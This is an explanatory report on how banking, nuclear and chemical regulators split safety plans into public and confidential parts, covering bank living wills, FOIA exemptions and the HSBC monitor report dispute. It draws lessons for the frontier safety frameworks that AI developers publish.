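# Public summaries and confidential safety plans: lessons from banking, nuclear and chemical regulation for AI developers

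## What is tiered disclosure of a safety plan, and why do regulators use it?

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks in the United States to write resolution plans, commonly called living wills. Each bank must explain how it could fail and go through bankruptcy without serious damage to the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits) review the plans. Each plan has a confidential section and a public section, which anyone can find through a search page on the Federal Reserve's website.

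A 2007 rule in the Federal Register required chemical plants at high risk of terrorist attack to identify the weak points in their security and write a site security plan. Nearby residents could not read the plan, a summary of it, or the government's letter approving it. Legal authority for the programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), expired on 27 July 2023, according to the U.S. Code (2023).

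Both arrangements are tiered disclosure, a rule that lets different readers see different amounts of the same plan or information. The regulator holds the full, protected version. The public sees less or nothing, and some regimes add a middle tier of outsiders whom the government has vetted.

Developers of advanced AI now face the same decision about what to publish and what to keep confidential. They publish frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Some of the detail behind these frameworks could help an attacker or a rival, but a framework without any detail gives outsiders little to check.

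### Four ways to divide the information

A company can write a summary for the public, as banks do from a list of eleven topics in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). The topics include the names of important subsidiaries, the main business lines, assets and funding, foreign operations and the principal officers. The last topic is the resolution strategy, described "at a high level", including the range of buyers who might take over the company or its parts. A bank has to cover each topic only as far as it is material to understanding the company. The bank therefore chooses the words and much of the depth, and readers cannot see what it left out.

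A redacted document does show its gaps. Redaction means removing specific passages before publication, so the reader keeps the original wording and can judge roughly how much is missing. A long court fight over the bank HSBC gives an idea of how this might work. In 2012 the Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecuting HSBC over money-laundering and sanctions failures, on condition that an independent monitor check its reforms. The monitor's report of January 2015 ran to more than a thousand pages. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026), Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with several things blacked out: details identifying employees, the names of countries, and any account of how criminals could exploit the bank. Five of the six country appendices were to stay sealed. An appeals court reversed the order in 2017,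 before the public saw anything. (The report is an outsider's assessment of a bank, not a plan by the bank, but much the same arguments come up over plans.)

An agency can keep an entire document secret and still release a verdict on it (a published finding). The public learned something about the HSBC report this way. The Department of Justice filed quarterly progress reports on the open court docket, and the one for April 2015 summarised the monitor's conclusions. The monitor found that HSBC had made progress, but too slowly in its corporate culture and compliance technology. Some senior managers had also pushed back against internal auditors, which made a final audit report more favourable to the business. The summary was fairly damaging, but readers have to trust it because they cannot compare it with the monitor's report.

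Supervised access lets chosen people read protected material under conditions. For chemical security plans, the Department of Homeland Security's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* required readers to be authorised users with a need to know. This meant that they needed that particular information to do an authorised job, so a worried resident would not qualify. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a much looser version for offsite consequence analyses, in which chemical facilities estimate how far a worst-case release would reach and how many people it could affect. Under the rules in the EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, anyone with government photo identification can read these estimates and take notes, though they may not photocopy them. The EPA does not vet readers, but it limits them to ten facilities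 a month anywhere in the country, plus all those that could affect the area where they live or work.

A regime can use several of these forms together. Bank regulators publish the banks' own summaries and also their feedback letters on the plans.

### Reasons for secrecy, and how far each one reaches

Regulators and companies give four reasons for withholding, and the reasons cover different information.

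Regulators keep parts of a safety plan confidential because an attacker could use them. Congress wrote this reason into nuclear law. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards information* provision requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to tell Congress why disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, and to justify its rules as "only the minimum restrictions needed". This reasoning plainly covers guard positions and gaps in an alarm system, but it is a poor fit for a plant's accident record or a general account of its safety measures. The government left both public when it restricted offsite consequence analyses in 2000. Judge Gleeson drew a similar line in the HSBC case. The parties warned that the monitor's report would help criminals, but he found much of it too general to be useful to them and allowed redaction only of passages that described usable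 methods.

Another reason for confidentiality is that competitors could profit from a company's technical methods, customer list or plans for a new market. This reason does not justify withholding facts the company already shares freely. Logically, it does not justify withholding merely embarrassing facts either, although the law has become more willing to let companies do so.

Another reason for confidentiality, mostly in banking, is the fear of a panic. Depositors who read that examiners doubt a bank may all withdraw their money at once, causing a bank to fail that would have survived. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies work, sets out this argument in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information* and adds the concern that people overreact to incomplete data. It seems to me that this last concern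 could just as easily support more disclosure, since publishing more would make the data less incomplete.

Regulators keep candid judgements about an open bank confidential because publishing them could cause a run. That reason no longer applies once the bank has failed, and Congress accepted this in 1991. *Exemption 8*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to information law, describes the resulting rule: when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum, the bank's regulator must release its inspector general's report on the loss to anyone who asks, removing only what would identify customers.

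The fourth reason, that companies are franker in private, applies most broadly because it protects a relationship and can therefore cover any page that relationship produced, however old or routine. Courts have accepted it even for the records of banks that no longer exist. Judge Gleeson thought that blacking out identifying details would protect HSBC's employees well enough. But Judge Rudolph Contreras, who heard a later suit by the journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, read the redacted report in private and ruled in January 2026 that releasing any portion of it would do foreseeable harm. *BuzzFeed Loses Bid To Unseal HSBC Laundering Report* (Berg, 2026) reports that he ruled this way because disclosure risked discouraging foreign regulators from cooperating. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) page listed an appeal as pending in July 2026.

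Two judges reviewed the same redactions under different bodies of law and reached opposite conclusions. Overclaiming means marking information as secret when the legal reason for secrecy does not cover it. Frankness is probably also the reason most open to overclaiming, because one can say of almost any sentence that its author would have been more guarded in public.

### What publication is for

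Publication lets outsiders check the work. An independent engineer or economist can find a mistake in a plan only if the public text includes the assumptions and numbers behind it, which are hard to fit in an executive summary. Publication can also lead investors, customers or people who live nearby to put pressure on a company.

The US government had to weigh that pressure against the risk of attack when a 1999 law required it to assess both effects of public access to offsite consequence analyses. The EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) reports that public access would give facilities an incentive to reduce the risk of accidents, while a searchable online database would raise the risk of deliberate releases. Both were forecasts, made before the new access rules existed. The EPA and the Department of Justice decided to provide paper copies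 of the analyses in at least 50 reading rooms and put the less sensitive parts of the plans online. The benefits assessment had also found that people respond far more to information already interpreted for them, so the agencies added a lookup service. A resident could submit an address and learn whether a worst-case release might reach it, without seeing the underlying analysis.

That service also helped with emergency preparation, for which different people need different amounts of detail. A household needs to know that it is at risk and what to do, while a fire crew needs to know what is in the tanks. Even under the closed CFATS regime, the statute required the Department of Homeland Security to give state and local officials the information necessary to prepare first responders.

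Publishing a plan can also hold a company to its promises, because reporters, staff and customers can compare them with what the company does. But this pressure can have little legal force. The bank rules give private parties no right to sue over a living will, and the plan does not bind the bankruptcy court that would handle the bank's failure. Members of the public can complain about a broken promise, but only the regulators can act on the plan.

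### The Freedom of Information Act

Most US disputes over these documents involve the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone request records from a federal agency. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), FOIA's main purpose is to inform the public about the federal government's operations, but disclosure can also alert Congress to matters that need oversight. FOIA applies to agencies, so people cannot use it to obtain a plan that a company never gives to the government.

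The act has nine exemptions, three of which matter most for safety plans. Even where an exemption applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected material. Since 2016, to withhold material, it must also show either that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects or that the law prohibits disclosure. In an earlier round of the HSBC case, *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice*, Rogers (2024) explained that whether an exemption covers a record and whether release would do harm are separate questions, and that an agency cannot answer the harm question with general statements about the whole document.

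Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes secret. According to the Department of Justice, that statute must either leave the agency no discretion, or set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of material to withhold. A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the exemption expressly. The Department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, which covers the 2023 fiscal year, lists both nuclear safeguards information and offsite consequence analyses. The 2016 harm test does not apply here, because Congress has already made the judgement about harm. Congress went further for chemical security plans and provided that FOIA "shall not apply" to them.

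Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person. For over forty years, courts generally asked whether releasing information that a company had been required to submit would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, information now qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Evidence that a company keeps information private has therefore largely replaced proof of competitive harm. The 2016 harm test still applies as well, so requesters can still challenge withholding on that ground.

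Exemption 8 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers material in or related to reports that a supervising agency writes or uses on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. Courts read it very broadly. The federal appeals court in Washington has let agencies withhold an entire examination report, including parts that do not concern the bank's condition. The exemption is meant to protect banks from runs and to keep them cooperative with their examiners. No equivalent exists for chemical plants or software companies.

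### The regimes compared

Of the three regimes, only banking splits a single plan into public and confidential sections. A nuclear reactor has separate documents, including a secret security plan and a safety analysis that is mostly public. Chemical facilities came under two programmes, one for security plans, with no public part, and one for accident plans, which are largely public.

| Regime | Who writes the plan | Who sees all of it | Who decides what is secret | What the public gets |
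|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank living wills | The bank | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Regulators set the public topics, the bank drafts the text, and FOIA exemptions govern the rest | A summary by the bank, and regulators' feedback letters |
| Nuclear plant security plans | The plant operator | The NRC and authorised people with a need to know | The NRC, under the Atomic Energy Act | None of the protected security detail, but most of the plant's safety analysis |
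| Chemical site security plans (CFATS, to July 2023) | The facility | The Department of Homeland Security and authorised people with a need to know | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | No part of the plan |
| Chemical accident plans, with offsite consequence analysis | The facility | The EPA and emergency planning officials | Congress, with rules by the EPA and the Department of Justice | Most of the plan, and the offsite analysis in reading rooms without copying |

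## How are bank living wills divided and judged?

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with no usable plan for its own failure. Courts and administrators in several countries took charge of different parts of the group, trading partners cancelled their contracts, and lenders pulled back from other firms they feared would fail next. Within three weeks, Congress authorised up to $700 billion to support the financial system. *Living Wills* (Carpenter, 2014) describes avoiding another such rescue as a chief objective of the Dodd-Frank Act.

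Section 165(d) of the act requires living wills. Congress also created a fallback, under which the FDIC can liquidate a failing company itself if regulators and the Treasury Secretary agree that bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The living wills are supposed to make the fallback unnecessary and to change the companies, since a bank that cannot describe an orderly bankruptcy may have to simplify its structure or rewrite its contracts until it can.

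### What one plan contains

Congress first applied section 165(d) to bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets, and more than 130 institutions had filed a plan by the end of 2014. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the requirement to groups with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2019) set the current timetable. The eight US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important file every two years, and other large banks file every three. Both groups alternate between a full plan and a shorter targeted one, in which they update the core financial analysis and answer questions the agencies set beforehand. The remaining companies, mostly foreign banks with smaller American businesses, report only what has changed since their last plan.

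A company can move in and out of these groups. American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) reports that the company filed plans between 2013 and 2017, dropped out under the 2019 rule, and returned when it moved into a higher regulatory category in August 2024. A team in its treasury department leads the work, and a committee of senior managers reviews the main assumptions. The board must approve the plan before it is filed and record the approval in its minutes.

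In their living wills, banks have to allow for a failure in a severe recession, using economic conditions that the Federal Reserve supplies, and they may not rely on extraordinary government support.

The bank then separates the public section from the confidential one. Seven of the eleven public topics have a much more detailed counterpart in the full plan:

| Topic | Public section | What a full plan adds |
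|---|---|---|
| Legal entities | Names of the important subsidiaries | Who owns and manages each one, and which operations depend on it |
| Finances | Assets, liabilities, capital and main funding sources, for the whole group or by segment | A balance sheet for the parent alone, and figures for each important subsidiary |
| Derivatives and hedging | A description of the activities | Where the bank books its trades, its main hedges and how it sets exposure limits |
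| Payment and clearing systems | A list of important memberships | Which subsidiaries and operations use each system |
| Information systems | A description of the important ones | An inventory with owners and licences, and any gaps in what the systems can report |
| Governance of the planning | Structure and processes | Internal controls, and the results of any exercises that tested the plan |
| Strategy | A high-level description, including the range of possible buyers | Assumptions, actions, timetable, funding needs, weaknesses and planned repairs |

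The other four public topics are the core business lines, foreign operations, supervisory authorities and principal officers. A full plan also names the bank's major trading partners and analyses whether the failure of any of them could bring the bank down, but the public list has no equivalent of that analysis. Weaknesses are not on the list either, so a bank can admit a serious problem to its regulators and leave it out of the public summary.

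American Express's public section is 27 pages long. Its headings follow the official list almost item by item, with an added section on improvements since 2017. The strategy takes up about two pages. Under it, the parent company, its main operating subsidiary and its bank would fail, while three service companies would keep running. The parent and the operating subsidiary would go through bankruptcy. The FDIC would take over the bank and move its assets and deposits into a temporary "bridge" bank. A single company, most likely a large global financial institution, would then buy the whole business.

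This strategy is concrete enough for an outsider to dispute, for instance by asking how many institutions are big enough to buy American Express during a severe recession. But the summary gives no timetable for the sale and no estimate of the cash needed to keep the business going until then. It mentions alternative strategies but leaves their description to the confidential plan.

The agencies keep the confidential section secret as far as the law permits, and the bank can ask them to protect its commercial information under FOIA. When a bank asks the agencies to waive some requirements for its next plan, it must list those requirements in a public section, but it gives its reasons in a confidential one.

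### Single point of entry

American Express expects that several of its companies would enter insolvency proceedings if it failed, an approach that regulators call multiple point of entry. The largest US banks instead plan for a single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes into bankruptcy and the subsidiaries, including the bank that holds the deposits, keep operating.

For this to work, the parent's investors have to absorb the subsidiaries' losses. Suppose a parent owns one bank and has lent it $50 billion. The parent has borrowed $60 billion from bondholders. The bank loses $80 billion on bad loans, and the parent forgives the $50 billion loan.

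| Bank's balance sheet, $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the parent forgives its loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 920 | 920 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Owed to the parent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Equity | 70 | −10 | 40 |

The bank is solvent again, but its parent is now insolvent. Before the loss, the parent had $120 billion in assets, consisting of its $70 billion stake in the bank and the $50 billion loan. Now it has a stake worth $40 billion and still owes its bondholders $60 billion, so it files for bankruptcy. The shareholders lose all $60 billion of their equity. The bondholders lose $20 billion and might receive shares in a reorganised company in place of the remaining $40 billion. Together these losses cover the $80 billion, and the depositors lose nothing.

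This works only if the parent has enough to give. If the bank lost $150 billion, its assets would fall to $850 billion, and it could not pay the $880 billion it owes outsiders even after the parent forgave the loan. A real group has many subsidiaries, so the parent must also have enough money in the one that needs it. Even a bank that is solvent on paper can run out of cash.

Trading partners could also defeat the strategy. Some financial contracts let one side cancel if the other side's parent goes bankrupt, and a wave of cancellations could drain a healthy subsidiary. According to Carpenter, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC therefore recommended in 2014 that banks change these cancellation clauses. They also recommended more long-term unsecured debt, which in the example would mean more bondholders to absorb the loss.

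### The separate plan for the insured bank

In a successful single point of entry resolution, the insured bank never fails. The FDIC also has to prepare for the case where it does, so it requires a separate plan for the insured depository institution (IDI). The IDI plan assumes that the FDIC has taken over the bank, and only the FDIC judges the plan. American Express has to file both a group plan and an IDI plan for its bank in Utah. American Express (2023) is the company's comment letter on a proposal to revise the IDI plan requirements for banks with $100 billion or more in assets.

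Congress required the 165(d) plan by statute, while the FDIC created the IDI plan by regulation. American Banker's *Gould floats bare-bones resolution planning revamp* reports that Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has argued that the FDIC clearly exceeded its authority in creating the IDI plan. The OCC supervises national banks, and Gould has a vote on the FDIC's board.

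The verdicts have different names too. For IDI plans, the FDIC uses "material weakness" and, for lesser concerns, "significant finding". In a statement to the FDIC (2024), a board member who opposed the revised rule welcomed the milder category but preferred that the FDIC give specific feedback on problems as they arose rather than vote on entire plans. The FDIC proposed further changes to the IDI requirements in June 2026.

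### Shortcomings, deficiencies and sanctions

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each assess a 165(d) plan and then decide what they can say jointly. They can demand more information from the bank and question its staff. They have twelve months to send the bank a letter with their findings, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

The milder formal finding is a shortcoming, a weakness or gap that raises questions about whether the plan is feasible. The bank should explain or fix it by the next plan. Otherwise, the agencies may treat it as a deficiency, which is a weakness that could undermine the plan's feasibility, alone or together with others. The agencies identify deficiencies when they jointly decide that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Dodd-Frank Act does not define "credible", which leaves the agencies much discretion.

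A bank with a deficiency normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. These sanctions end once the bank fixes the deficiency. If it has not done so after two years, the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business.

Both agencies must agree at each step. If the FDIC finds a deficiency and the Federal Reserve does not, the bank avoids formal rejection and the sanctions that could follow. The worst joint finding it can receive on that point is a shortcoming.

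### The published findings, 2012 to 2026

The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were slow to reject any. In August 2014 the agencies announced that the second plans of the 11 largest filers, some of them tens of thousands of pages long, all fell short. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding. Without a joint rejection, the agencies had no basis for imposing sanctions and could only threaten them over the next plans.

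The agencies first jointly rejected plans in April 2016. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) lists the five banks whose plans failed: JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions* (2016) notes that the agencies could not agree about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Neither agency found Citigroup's plan "not credible", according to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, though it too had shortcomings to address.

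The agencies required all eight banks to respond by October and to write a public section for the response as well. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016) gave transparency as the reason. In December the agencies accepted revisions from four of the five banks whose plans they had rejected, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016).

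Wells Fargo was the exception. The agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They lifted the restrictions about four months later, in April 2017, after accepting another revision, and never had to consider forcing a sale.

In June 2024 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both found a weakness in Citigroup's plan for unwinding its derivatives, but the FDIC considered it a deficiency and the Federal Reserve only a shortcoming. The milder finding prevailed, so anyone who read only the joint finding would not have known that the FDIC wanted to reject the plan. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase also received shortcomings over derivatives.

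By May 2026 all four banks had fixed these problems to the agencies' satisfaction. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) also reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones.

The letters of September 2026 were harder to interpret. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in it or in the plans of 14 other banks. They did not call the problem a shortcoming either, which is odd because their rule defines a shortcoming as something that raises questions about a plan's feasibility. The public learned that the regulators had serious doubts, but the formal categories gave little help in judging how serious they were.

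Gould voted against the American Express letter. He complained that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it didn't, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026). He also thought the company's safest responses would be costly and inappropriate for a bank that is not systemically important. If Gould is right, outsiders can hardly use the letter to check the company's sale strategy, because even the company may not know exactly what the regulators doubt.

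### Did the findings change the banks?

The 2016 rejections made the banks rewrite their plans. Four banks satisfied both agencies within eight months, and Wells Fargo did so within about a year. The derivatives findings of 2024 also led to repairs. But in each case the agencies defined the problem, reviewed the repair largely in confidence and announced that it was good enough. Outsiders could see that the verdict had changed, but they had much less evidence of what had changed inside the bank.

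Structural change is harder to attribute to the findings. In March 2017 the agencies acknowledged "significant restructuring" at Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS (Federal Reserve, 2017). The four had formed intermediate holding companies, which gather a foreign bank's American subsidiaries under one US parent. A separate Federal Reserve rule already required large foreign banks to do this, so the living wills explain at most part of the restructuring.

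American Express reports that since 2017 it has merged two insured banks, closed its bank's only branch in the Cayman Islands and reduced its number of legal entities. Congress wanted this kind of simplification. For much of that time, though, the company did not have to file a 165(d) plan, and it may have had ordinary business reasons to simplify.

The reviews appear to have affected the banks' money as well as their paperwork, and some of the better evidence for this comes from a critic. In a statement published by the OCC (2026), Gould objected that the agencies had used feedback letters and guidance to introduce "costly and complicated" capital and liquidity requirements. These concern how much capital and cash a bank would need in a failure, and whether its subsidiaries could get it in time. They address the weak points in the single point of entry example, and a bank cannot meet them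 just by writing a better description.

### Writing to the reviewers' template

A bank can learn what reviewers want in its next plan by reading its last feedback letter carefully. In 2016 the agencies disclosed seven elements they use to assess living wills. *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* described this as a significant step towards meeting criticism from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Publishing the criteria was fairer to the banks but also made it easier to write a plan that would pass.

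Gould's statement on the May 2026 letters describes how such a template grows. The agencies first asked for plans, then for the capabilities to carry them out, and then for assurance that the capabilities work. In 2024 they sent letters telling the largest banks to build an "assurance framework" with at least five listed elements, and in the 2026 letters they discussed whether the banks had complied. Gould mainly objected that the agencies had created binding requirements without giving notice or a chance to comment. But the same process would also encourage a bank to concentrate on the listed elements and neglect dangers that aren't on the list.

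The agencies' letters follow templates too. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) includes one template letter for 53 foreign banks and another for a group of large banks whose plans were due in October 2025. A standard letter may be reasonable for banks with no serious problems, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how the banks' plans differ.

The agencies had defended their approach in the 2019 rule, well before Gould's criticism. They described the reviews as a repeated process that strengthens both the plans and the companies' ability to carry them out, with guidance and individual feedback to help companies prepare the next submission. The Federal Reserve can also go beyond a plan's text, using its bank examinations to check whether a company's information systems can produce the data behind the plan. A bank would find it harder to pass that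 kind of test by copying the expected language.

Gould expected more capabilities testing in the 2027 reviews and doubted that it would add much. He thought the failure of one of the largest banks would almost certainly not follow the bank's plan, however many requirements the agencies added. Others have worried about requiring too little. When the agencies proposed less frequent and shorter plans in 2019, one commenter asked them to wait until an economic downturn had tested the existing rule. The agencies went ahead, saying that several rounds of plans and feedback had already taught them what to improve.

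## What could outsiders learn from the public sections of living wills?

The first 11 banks to write living wills filed them in the summer of 2012. The week they were filed, Moore's *Scant detail in big banks' 'living wills'* reported on the radio programme Marketplace that the banks had publicly disclosed very few details. Over the next four years, two finance researchers, the GAO and a research office in the Treasury Department examined the public sections more carefully and mostly agreed, although the later sections were better than the first ones.

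### The first eleven public sections

Carmassi and Herring (2013), in *Living wills and cross-border resolution of systemically important banks*, compared the public sections of living wills from seven American and four European banks with the legal requirements and with whatever else the banks had made public. They describe the comparison in more detail in *Corporate Structures, Transparency and Resolvability of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2014).

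Carmassi and Herring mainly tested whether the banks had listed all their "material entities", the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter most to a bank's important operations. The rule sets no minimum size for these, so they used $50 billion in assets, the level at which Congress then required a whole banking group to write a living will. They searched commercial databases, securities filings and Federal Reserve records for subsidiaries at least that large, then looked for them in the banks' lists. Eight of the eleven banks had left out at least one. Citigroup had left out seven and Bank of America four. Morgan Stanley had left out its own parent company, though the rest of its public section mentioned it repeatedly.

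Most of the missing companies were intermediate holding companies, which sit between the parent and the operating businesses. If a bank lists all the businesses underneath, the reader may lose little. The omission matters more if the holding company borrows money or guarantees the debts of other companies in the group. Readers usually couldn't tell which was the case, because the public sections had almost no charts of who owned whom. Bank of America and Citigroup published ownership charts on their own websites that included holding companies missing from the living wills. In 2014 Bank of America added one of its missing companies to the list, but the reasons were unclear.

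The other numbers were just as hard to compare. State Street reported two core business lines and JPMorgan Chase reported 30. JPMorgan runs a wider range of businesses, but Carmassi and Herring suspected that the banks also used different definitions. Four of the eleven banks gave no balance sheet or income figures for any individual entity. The others gave them for one or two entities, usually including the insured bank, which has to publish its balance sheet anyway.

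Carmassi and Herring judged the public sections by whether they would help investors and trading partners price the risk of dealing with each bank. They had to infer this purpose because the regulators had been vague about why they wanted a public section. The Systemic Risk Council, a private group that presses for financial reform, supported the research. A reader with a more modest purpose in mind might have judged the banks less harshly, but the public sections still left out subsidiaries.

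### Did investors read them?

GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016) drew on interviews with 25 companies that had filed plans and 20 other interested parties, including bankruptcy lawyers, consultants, investors, academics and credit rating agencies. Nearly all of the nine academics and rating agencies found the public sections from 2012 to 2014 uninformative, saying that the information was thin or already available elsewhere. (GAO uses "nearly all" for 80 to 99 percent of a group, which here must mean eight of the nine.)

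Most of the companies had received few or no comments on their plans from shareholders or creditors. GAO also read transcripts of investor conferences that five of the larger filers held between August 2014 and June 2015. The companies generally did not bring up their living wills, though three securities analysts asked how work on them was progressing.

GAO chose many of its interviewees for their expertise and warned that its sample of companies could not be taken as representative of all filers. The transcripts may be better evidence, because nobody at those conferences was answering an auditor's question. The period also began just as regulators publicly criticised the plans of all 11 of the largest filers, when investors would probably have been curious.

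The banks certainly had more to tell outsiders. JPMorgan said that more than a thousand of its employees worked on its plan, according to *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017). Larger filers estimated to GAO that each plan cost between about $500,000 and $105 million. The range is wide partly because the lowest figure covers only outside advisers, while the highest includes staff and projects to improve the bank's systems. Some companies put in 55,000 hours a year on their plans, and others about a million.

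Outsiders also could not see much of the benefit of this work. Most of the larger filers and other interviewees told GAO that planning had left companies better prepared to fail in an orderly way, or could reduce the danger to the financial system. But around half did not expect a failing company to use its plan as a playbook. An official at one of the largest filers said the planning had been useful but the written plan probably would not be. The strategy that outsiders read in the public section might therefore be one the bank did not expect to follow.

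### More detail in 2015

In February 2015 the regulators told 12 large filers to include more detail in the public sections due that July. They wanted more about each material entity and how the bank would resolve it without wider damage. They also asked for a general description of what the bank would look like after resolution, and for the steps it had already taken to make its failure easier to manage.

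GAO went back to the people who had criticised the earlier public sections. Most of them thought the new ones were better. For example, the new sections explained more about the companies in each banking group and how those companies fund one another. The critics still wanted a consolidated balance sheet, and the same components from every bank so that they could compare them. One of the largest banks had expected more questions from shareholders because it was publishing more, but it saw no increase in inquiries or comments.

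The auditors could now use the public sections to count reforms. At least nine of the 11 largest filers reported steps to simplify their legal structure, such as closing subsidiaries or leaving some businesses. At least ten reported steps to keep shared services running during a failure, such as by moving essential staff and assets into separate service companies. The banks reported these steps themselves, but outsiders could at least hold them to what they reported.

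### Could an outsider judge whether a bank was ready to fail?

In *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?*, Bright, Glasserman and colleagues (2016) at the Treasury's Office of Financial Research examined whether the public sections of the eight largest US banks' plans explained regulators' recent verdicts on those plans. The sections filed in July 2015 ran from 30 to 102 pages. The researchers compared them with the 2014 sections and other public data, looking at each bank's complexity, the links between its subsidiaries, its foreign activities, and whether its parent company's balance sheet would suit a single-point-of-entry strategy.

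To assess complexity, the researchers counted the material entities and critical operations (those whose interruption could threaten US financial stability) that the banks had listed. None of the eight banks reported a change in its number of critical operations, and four reported no change in their number of material entities. The researchers concluded that the banks did not appear to have become simpler.

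GAO had read largely the same filings and found at least nine banks reporting simplification. Both findings could be right, because a bank could close hundreds of minor subsidiaries without changing its list of material ones. Readers of the public sections had no good way to tell how much a reported reform had achieved, and other public records did not resolve the question. The Federal Reserve's database listed 3,047 legal entities for Morgan Stanley in October 2015, but 1,976 of them were in a catch-all category that did not show what they did.

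The researchers counted 71 operational connections between subsidiaries in Bank of America's public section and seven in Wells Fargo's. Wells Fargo may have had a much simpler structure, or it may just have described less of it. The sections from Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and State Street had too little detail to count operational connections, although the researchers could count 20 financial ones in Citigroup's.

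The banks' descriptions of their foreign supervisors were also uneven. Foreign supervisors matter because each could seize local assets to protect local depositors, which would upset a plan that treats the group as a whole. Bright and colleagues compared the supervisors that banks mentioned with the number of jurisdictions in which they operated:

| Bank | Foreign supervisors in the 2015 public section | Jurisdictions at the end of 2014 |
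|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 2 mentioned | 100 |
| Goldman Sachs | 14 | 50 |
| Bank of America | 5 | 47 |
| Wells Fargo | No count possible, only a reference to authorities "in their host countries" | 30 |
| State Street | 9 | 29 |

The banks had to describe only their material supervisors, so the two columns need not match. A bank may have just a small office in most of the countries on its list. This explanation is less convincing for Citigroup, which Carmassi and Herring identified as the only one of the eight banks with more assets abroad than at home.

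The public sections did not contain enough information about the parent companies' balance sheets for readers to check whether a parent could absorb its subsidiaries' losses. A single-point-of-entry strategy is based on the parent's ability to do this.

The researchers concluded overall that nobody could determine from the public information whether these banks could go through bankruptcy without extraordinary government support. They added that the limited data appeared to confirm some of the regulators' concerns. This second claim is weaker, because their brief came out six weeks after the regulators announced the 2016 rejections, and because unchanged counts of self-defined categories would have looked much the same for a bank that had made real progress.

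### How a bank can comply and say little

None of these studies showed that the banks had broken the rule. The regulators had defined a core business line as one whose failure would cost the company material revenue, profit or franchise value "in the view of the covered company", so State Street's two lines and JPMorgan's 30 could both satisfy the definition. How a bank defines its core business lines also affects which subsidiaries it lists as material entities, because these are the entities significant to a core business line or a critical operation.

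A bank can also report categories where a reader would expect a count. For example, it may list clearing as one critical operation when it has several clearing businesses. Citigroup's 2012 public section listed 16 material payment, clearing and settlement systems, while Carmassi and Herring cite another source that put its memberships at 550. Many of the 550 may be trivial, but the section did not explain how Citigroup decided which systems were material.

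Finally, a bank can repeat what it has already published. When the regulators issued the original rule in 2011, they said the public information could be "high level in nature and based on publicly available information". Carmassi and Herring called this a safe harbour, because a bank that disclosed nothing new still complied. During the drafting, banks had worried that FOIA requests would expose details of their plans. The regulators shared this concern because they thought banks would give them less and poorer information if it might become public.

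A bank would break the rule if it skipped a required topic or left out a subsidiary that met the definition of a material entity. An outsider could notice a missing topic but would have almost no way to prove that a missing subsidiary was material, because the rule sets no numerical threshold. Regulators can check because they have the full plan, and FDIC staff did review the July 2015 public sections against the new guidance.

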